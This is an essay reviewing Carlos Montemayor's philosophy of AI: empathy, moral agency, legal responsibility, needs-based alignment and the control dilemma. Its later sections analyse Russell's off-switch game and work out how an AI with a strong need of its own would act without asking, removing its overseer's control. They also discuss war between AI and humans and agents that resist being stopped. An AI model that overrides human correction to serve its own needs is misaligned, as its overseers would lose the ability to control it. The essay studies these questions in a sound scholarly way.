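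Part of the disagreement is over how to define empathy. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a protocol for a review of the field, notes that healthcare usually defines it as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. AI could plausibly do both, and requiring it to feel something as well sets a stricter standard. *In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, goes further. It proposes that AI's expressions of empathy could improve human welfare, partly because those expressions lack some human biases, though it acknowledges serious pitfalls.

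In *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024), the requirement depends on how the AI is used. An assistant that helps with practical care may not need to make anyone feel cared for, but feeling cared for seems to matter in psychotherapy and in long-term treatment of chronic illness. *Why care resists coding* similarly distinguishes AI that supports a clinician, who remains answerable, from AI that takes over the relationship with the patient. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather's case is convincing mainly against the second kind.

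### Huckleberry Finn

Montemayor's main example of moral and epistemic standards diverging is from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a white boy, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when two armed men ask about the other person on his raft, he tells them the man is white.

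Huck does the right thing morally, but he acts against his own judgement and so fails by the standards of consistent reasoning. Montemayor follows the philosopher Nomy Arpaly in explaining that Huck is aware of Jim's dignity, and that this is more salient to him than his belief. A more consistent boy with the same beliefs would have handed Jim over. A machine that was excellent at applying whatever principles people had given it could do the same.

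Montemayor describes Huck's belief as true because the law and customs of the time condemned helping Jim. But Huck can hold that belief and still help Jim, since people can knowingly break a bad law. The belief that helping Jim is morally wrong does conflict with helping him, but it is false. So the example doesn't show a good knower setting his knowledge aside. Huck has noticed something true about Jim that his upbringing taught him to overlook, which looks like an epistemic success as well as a moral one.

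The story also doesn't settle whether Huck acted from feeling. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued in 1974 that Huck's sympathy overcame his bad morality. Arpaly thinks Huck was responding to good moral reasons that he couldn't put into words. Montemayor writes of Huck's awareness of dignity in the introduction and of his emotions of care in the fourth chapter. Only Bennett's reading makes the case depend on feeling, since on Arpaly's reading an agent without feelings might conceivably respond to the same reasons.

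Montemayor finds clinical evidence of a similar split in Capgras syndrome. A patient recognises every detail of his wife's appearance but no longer has the feeling of familiarity, and concludes that she is an impostor. Montemayor infers that recognition and familiarity are separate capacities, one epistemic and the other emotional. But the patient is now wrong about who his wife is, so losing a feeling has damaged his knowledge. This somewhat weakens the claim that machines could be knowers. Montemayor could answer that human minds have come to rely on the feeling of familiarity, and that a machine that never had it would not be impaired by its absence.

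### Whether a moral agent must feel

Montemayor's case that moral agents must have feelings rests largely on what morality is about. Utilitarians want to reduce suffering, and he argues that even Kantian respect for persons draws on people's emotional need for dignity. He adds that moral rules need interpreting, since killing in self-defence differs from murder, and that an agent with no emotional needs could not see why people have such rules. These points show that morality concerns beings who feel, but not that whoever acts morally towards those beings must feel too. In the healthcare paper, Montemayor and colleagues had said that the recipient of empathy must have experiences but the giver need not. They based their case on motivation instead, while Montemayor's 2023 book bases the case on experience again.

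The book also cites people born unable to feel pain, who supposedly cannot empathise with others' pain, but the evidence is more mixed. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested twelve such patients. They tended to underestimate the pain in videos of injuries that gave no emotional cues, but they judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did. Their general capacity for emotional empathy seemed to help them. People can apparently respond to a particular kind of suffering they have never felt, though perhaps not if they have no feelings at all.

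The philosopher Jeanette Kennett made a broader case against requiring empathy for moral agency in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002). She argued that some autistic people have great difficulty imagining what others feel but are still conscientious moral agents, because they care about doing what they have reason to do. Psychopaths, in her view, lack that concern. Later research has complicated the claim that autistic people lack empathy. The people she describes also have feelings, so her argument is a stronger objection to the premise that moral agency needs empathy than to the premise that it needs experience.

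Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that moral agency does not require experience. They define an agent as anything that interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside prompt and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is moral if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They call this "mind-less morality" and separate accountability from responsibility. If a program harms patients, people can identify it as the source of the harm and correct or delete it without blaming it.

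Montemayor could accept nearly all of this and say that Floridi and Sanders have described extensional equivalence. Whether their thinner notion is enough depends on what people want from a moral agent. It is enough for preventing harm, but remorse, forgiveness and blame seem to require an agent that cares about its wrongdoing, and here Montemayor's view is more plausible. Still, his reasons for thinking that a moral agent must care are better than his reasons for thinking that caring must be felt.

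### Whether a machine could feel

The other doubtful premise is that no computer could have experiences. The dissociation thesis cannot establish this on its own. Montemayor adds that a program can be copied without limit, whereas nobody can copy the way a subject feels an emotion from her own perspective. But people are born with their own perspectives without being copies of anyone, so the fact that each perspective is unique does not show that a machine could not have one.

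Functionalists hold that a mental state depends on what it does in a system, not on what the system is made of. Montemayor largely agrees about knowledge, saying that many kinds of intelligence do not depend on particular hardware. In 1995, David Chalmers argued that the functionalist view also applies to experience. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so her behaviour never changes. If the final silicon brain had no experience, either her experience vanished when the surgeons replaced a single neuron, or it faded while she went on sincerely reporting vivid colours. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original.

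Montemayor could object that feelings depend on the heart, gut and hormones as well as neurons, but the functionalist would then replace those too. He could also deny that chips could ever do the job, but that is a prediction about engineering, and he says that his obstacle is not technical. Montemayor and colleagues had already considered conscious silicon and argued that it would still lack the social and emotional motivation that empathy requires. But if the chips duplicated the brain of a devoted nurse, it is hard to see why that motivation would be missing.

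Chalmers's argument has little bearing on present chatbots, because their organisation is very different from a brain's. But it does show that Montemayor's "never" needs more support than he gives it.

### Legal responsibility

Montemayor holds that legal responsibility is independent of moral responsibility, so a system that only simulated moral agency might conceivably be legally responsible. Corporations are a precedent, since courts hold them liable although they have no feelings. This seems to conflict with the book's glossary, which reserves genuine responsibility for agents with motives of their own and lists legal responsibility among its types. The two are compatible if the law can assign liability by convention to something that is not genuinely responsible.

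Montemayor holds the companies responsible for existing systems. A lawyer whose client has been hit by a defective truck pursues the driver or the manufacturer, not the truck. A developer cannot excuse itself because its network is opaque. He also considers two conditions for meaningful human control that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts, and people must be able to trace each of its actions to a human who helped design or operate it. Montemayor thinks a system without motives of its own could meet both conditions, but a fully autonomous agent could not meet the second.

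If people can trace a simulator's actions to a person or a firm, the victim already has someone to sue, usually with assets or insurance to pay the damages. This is a reason against making the simulator itself liable. A machine whose actions nobody could trace this way would be a stronger candidate for legal responsibility, and much closer to the autonomous agent of Montemayor's theory than to a simulation of one.

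## What kind of alignment is achievable (2023–2026)

Nobody could be fully responsible for what an autonomous machine did, so people would want it to pursue goals that fit human values. Researchers call this value alignment and usually treat it as one problem. Montemayor thinks it is several problems, because moral, epistemic and political standards differ, and a system that meets one may fail another.

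In one of Montemayor's examples, Mexico gave members of Indigenous communities individual property rights when it signed NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, supposedly to free them. The change broke up the collective ownership through which these communities had met their needs. Suppose a village had asked an AI adviser whether to divide its land. The adviser might forecast land prices accurately, which would be epistemic alignment, and still treat a widow's eviction as acceptable. Even an accurate and considerate adviser might be accountable only to the few villagers who could pay for it, which would be a political failure.

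The political problem does not depend on whether AI ever becomes truly intelligent. Montemayor worries that a few companies or governments will keep the best systems as industrial or military secrets and shut everyone else out of producing knowledge.

### Needs instead of preferences

Much technical work on alignment is meant to fit machines to people's preferences. Montemayor would rather start from needs, because he thinks they vary much less. One neighbour wants a fast car and another wants a bus route, but both need to get to work. Here he follows the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, in which people's freedom is measured by what they are actually able to do and be.

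His second chapter sorts an agent's needs into four kinds:

- Representational needs, such as knowing where food and danger are.
- Biological needs, which keep the body in working order.
- Emotional needs, which organise social life and underlie care for others.
- Rational needs, above all the need to give other people consistent reasons for what one does.

Montemayor ranks needs using the work of the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who in 1943 arranged them in five levels: physiological needs, safety, love, esteem and self-actualization, which means developing one's abilities. Maslow later added needs for knowledge and beauty below self-actualization, and a need for transcendence above it. He thought that several needs usually drive the same action. He also thought that, while hunger fades once a person has eaten, needs near the top usually grow as they are met, as when a violinist who is improving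 wants to improve further.

A machine that ignored this structure could satisfy a preference without serving the reason behind it. Montemayor uses Stuart Russell's example of someone who wants to stand on the summit of Everest. A machine flies her there by helicopter, and she is disappointed because she wanted to climb it herself.

The evidence supports shared needs better than a fixed ranking of them. In 2011, Louis Tay and Ed Diener reported on surveys of about 60,000 people in 123 countries. In every region, people whose needs for things like food, safety, company and respect were better met tended to report greater well-being. But the order in which they met these needs made little difference to their well-being, and having good relationships was associated with greater well-being even among people who were short of food. Montemayor grants that people with similar needs can rank them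 differently. The villagers, for example, might all need income and a community but still disagree about dividing the land.

### Attending to the same things

On Montemayor's view, shared needs produce alignment by leading agents to attend to the same things for similar reasons. He imagines two people who notice a squirrel in a park. Their judgements agree because there is a squirrel and both can reliably pick it out. They also need to agree on why they are looking. Two friends sharing a joke will care about the squirrel's antics, while two biologists will care about its species.

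Values are supposed to work similarly. Two people who need each other's friendship will notice the same slights and kindnesses, and give up lesser wishes to protect it. The difficulty is that people can't see values as they can see the squirrel. The philosopher Graham Oddie argues that values are real and cause people to respond to them. Montemayor does not commit to this view and requires only something stable enough to support a consensus. Money and rights have this kind of stability, since people plan around them together even though nobody can see them.

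This makes alignment about values more fragile than alignment about squirrels. An observer who doubts that a squirrel is there can look again, but people who disagree about a right have less to check, because the right depends partly on the consensus they are trying to reach.

A machine with similar needs could in principle join in. The abstract of Montemayor's book calls this the best way to guarantee alignment, but in the text Montemayor describes alignment between free agents as never perfectly uniform and says there can be no guarantee in advance that an autonomous machine would be safe.

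### The control dilemma

Giving a machine needs of its own makes it harder to control. Montemayor argues that a system under complete human control is only automation, while an autonomous system is by definition beyond full control. AI is therefore "either big trouble or no problem at all". He thinks this dilemma follows from what intelligence is, so no advance in engineering could remove it. The machine also wouldn't have to be smarter than people to be dangerous. He imagines machines that are about as intelligent as gorillas, copy themselves without limit and stop obeying.

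The dilemma is less stark than it sounds, because control comes in degrees. A surgeon decides how to operate, but the hospital can still suspend her. Montemayor accepts that some dependence is compatible with intelligence and rules out only absolute subservience, so an agent could act on its own needs within limits. A tool with no needs can also do great damage if people give it a bad objective or too much access, so the claim that tools pose "no problem at all" is wrong. Montemayor elsewhere calls automation a dangerous tool.

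Montemayor aims the dilemma mainly at Russell. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes that we stop building machines that pursue their own objectives and instead build beneficial machines, whose actions can be expected to achieve our objectives. Montemayor replies that such a machine would have no needs to satisfy for itself and so could not be intelligent. Russell could accept this, because he wants a competent machine that helps people and does not need it to be an agent in Montemayor's sense.

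Russell also has an answer about control. His machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out unsure what they are and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. In the book's example, a robot called Robbie is about to book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. As far as Robbie can tell, the booking is worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 10. If Robbie asks first, Harriet will stop it in the 40% of cases where the booking would make her worse off. She will approve the other 60%, which are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. In general, where U is the unknown value of a plan,

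E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of letting a person decide, and the right side is the best the machine can do by deciding for itself. Robbie therefore has a reason to let Harriet switch it off.

This gives people a kind of control that the dilemma leaves out, because Robbie can make its own plans and still accept correction. But the advantage disappears if Robbie becomes certain of what Harriet wants, and it shrinks if she judges badly. Vincent Conitzer also argues, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, that people would struggle to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them. Harriet, who can assess a hotel booking, might not be able to assess a plan to reorganise the economy.

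### Whose objectives

Montemayor also asks who "we" are when Russell says that machines should achieve "our" objectives. He divides the question into two problems. The Authority Problem is who gets to decide what counts as valuable and how to rank it. The Utility-Value Mismatch arises if every machine serves its own user, because nothing then ensures that the users' preferences are compatible or good. He points out that people's online preferences converge on things like pizza, nappies, pornography and video games.

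Russell replies that he means "preferences" in a technical sense, covering everything from pizza to paradise. Montemayor objects that a life in which both got the same treatment would hardly be worth living. But Russell's definition doesn't give them the same weight. It includes whatever a person cares about, however far into the future, so if someone cares far more about her children than about pizza, her preferences reflect this. Montemayor also suggests that Russell equates preferences with behaviour, but he doesn't. For example, a chess player can blunder into checkmate without preferring to lose.

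Russell takes "we" to mean everyone. He wants machines to model each person's preferences separately and, as a starting point, to give them equal weight. He also discusses the economist John Harsanyi's proposal to disregard wishes to harm other people. This is a better answer than Montemayor acknowledges, but equal weight and the exclusion of malice are moral principles, and somebody has to choose them. Montemayor is right that a technical definition of preference cannot settle who has the authority to do so. The same question arises for his own hierarchy of needs, since somebody must decide whether the villagers' income ranks above their common land. He says the decision should be democratic and fair, but his second chapter does not describe a procedure for making it.

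### Alignment for different kinds of system

Montemayor's account allows one kind of alignment for tools, another for epistemic agents, and a third for systems that merely behave as moral agents would.

| System | Alignment the account allows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | People design and control it to serve their values, as they do with other artefacts | It has no needs or values of its own, and serves whoever controls it |
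| Autonomous epistemic agent | It shares cognitive needs with people and can attend with them to evidence and relevant problems | Nobody fully controls it, and agreement about facts does not bring moral agreement |
| System that only simulates moral agency | Its conduct can meet standards that people set and enforce | It does not feel the needs that the standards protect |

A machine could be both an epistemic agent and a moral simulator. On Montemayor's view of moral agency, any purely computational agent would have to be both.

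Montemayor proposes human rights as the standard for such systems. People learn what others need partly by feeling with them, and a machine without feelings cannot learn it that way. Rights put the most important needs into a form that such a machine can still comply with, so it could respect a child's right to schooling without sympathy for the child. Montemayor bases these rights on human needs, especially the need to develop one's abilities and direct one's own life. These rights already exist in international law, so designers do not have to prove one moral theory true. They also protect everyone, whereas a national law covers one country and a company's product serves its users.

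Many others have also chosen human rights as their standard. *Decoloniality impact assessment for AI*, a review of frameworks for assessing AI systems, found that human rights were the most prominent concern the frameworks shared, but that they neglected unequal power and Global South ways of knowing. This neglect is relevant to the Mexican case, where the government presented individual property rights as liberation. Rights also need interpreting, and Montemayor doubts that an unfeeling agent could see their point. Human rights are therefore more useful to people judging a system's conduct than to a system applying them on its own.

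### From collective agent to collective tool

In the sixth chapter of his book, Montemayor asks whether AIs are essentially collective agents. His models are institutions such as banks, governments and scientific agencies, which combine the work of many people and can act in ways that no single member could. He suggests that AI may be best understood as a similar kind of collective agency in matters of knowledge. Whether such a collective would have its own needs and motives, which his criterion requires of an agent, he treats as a further question.

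The comparison could help with a gap in his theory. Nobody has shown that software has needs, but the people who work for a bank or depend on it do. If the agent is the whole group, including its machines, the people can supply the needs. But then there is little reason to call the software itself an agent.

In November 2025, Montemayor and Carolyn Dicey Jennings, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at the University of California, Merced, published *Attention and collective interests in artificial intelligence: In search of a regulatory framework* in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*. They argue that AI is a tool that enables collective attention, not a standalone agent.

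Jennings's earlier essay *The death and rebirth of attention* helps to explain why collective attention might need regulating. Jennings writes that evolution and upbringing give people their first interests. When these conflict, a person can make an effort to favour one, and so gradually shape what they care about. Social media redirects this power towards incentives that are not the user's own. Jennings describes the result as a trade of individual power for collective power, with benefits as well as risks.

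A traffic app is an example of such a trade. Thousands of phones report their speed, and the app warns each driver about a jam that none of them could see alone. Unlike the drivers, who want to get home, the app has no need to get anywhere. But its owner could send drivers past shops that pay for the traffic, and they might never notice. Regulators who see the app as a tool will ask whose interests it serves and who can change that.

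The 2025 paper mostly develops ideas from the book, where Montemayor had already suggested that existing AI was extensionally equivalent at best, with no needs of its own, and had proposed that AI be understood collectively. The paper differs in treating AI as an instrument, whereas in the book he considered whether AI itself might be a collective agent. If the paper's claim is about present systems, it is consistent with the book's view that a future machine could become an epistemic agent. It would revise that view only if it meant that AI could never be more than a tool.

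Christian List, a philosopher who works on group decisions, draws a different conclusion from the same comparison. In *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), he treats corporations and AI systems as two kinds of non-human agent that pursue goals. He tentatively argues that some AI systems, like some corporations, might qualify as responsible agents. He can argue this because his standard for agency does not require an agent to have needs. Jennings and Montemayor's position leaves responsibility with the people and institutions that use the tool.

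Courts may not need to settle this dispute to decide who is responsible for an AI system's conduct. According to *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 legal article, they can adapt existing rules on agents and corporations without making the system a legal person. This approach fits the view of AI as a tool, but it would also work for a system that was an agent in its own right.

### Allies or rivals

The book's more ambitious proposal was that machines with needs like ours would come to share our values. Human history gives limited support for this. In 1788 Immanuel Kant mocked the harmony between King Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V, who both wanted Milan. They fought over it for decades because they valued the same thing. People with the same needs for land, water and safety have fought many wars.

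Shared needs make cooperation easier because they help people predict one another and work out what a fair bargain must offer, and they give each side something to lose. Having something to lose matters in a current dispute about the legal status of AI agents. In 2026, according to Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and run corporations and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody could hold such an agent accountable, since it has no money to lose and no body to imprison. People could deter or reward a machine with needs of its own, at least if they controlled something it needed.

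But a bargain also depends on the balance of power. According to the philosopher Simon Goldstein, the possibility of war between AI and humanity rests on a key assumption that one AI, or several acting together, will gain enough power to compete strategically with states. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 why even rational parties may fight when power is shifting. A party that expects to grow stronger cannot easily make a credible promise to honour today's bargain later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Shared needs do not make such a promise more credible.

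A lot depends on which needs the machine has. The need for knowledge is a good one to share, because one agent can learn something without leaving less for anyone else. But electricity and computer chips are limited, so a machine that needed them for its own purposes would compete with people for them. Needs would also give the machine a claim to consideration, and people might then have to weigh its interests against their own. In *Interview by Richard Marshall*, Montemayor suggests there might be a case for protecting AIs for their epistemic value alone, even though he doubts they will ever be moral agents.

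Russell's example shows how a need could undermine control. Suppose Robbie has a need of its own that the hotel booking would satisfy, and satisfying it is worth s on the same scale. Booking at once is now worth 10 + s to Robbie. Asking is worth 18 + 0.6s, because Harriet still blocks the booking 40% of the time. Robbie will ask if s is below 20 but will book without asking if s is higher, so a strong enough need would take away Harriet's control over the booking.

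People with strong and conflicting needs often hold back because they care about each other. On Montemayor's account, a machine would have some of our reasons to compete but none of our sympathy. He also holds that the most basic need of any intelligent agent is to exercise its autonomy freely. If his theory is right, designers who tried to build an agent that strongly needed knowledge but barely minded being stopped might find it impossible.
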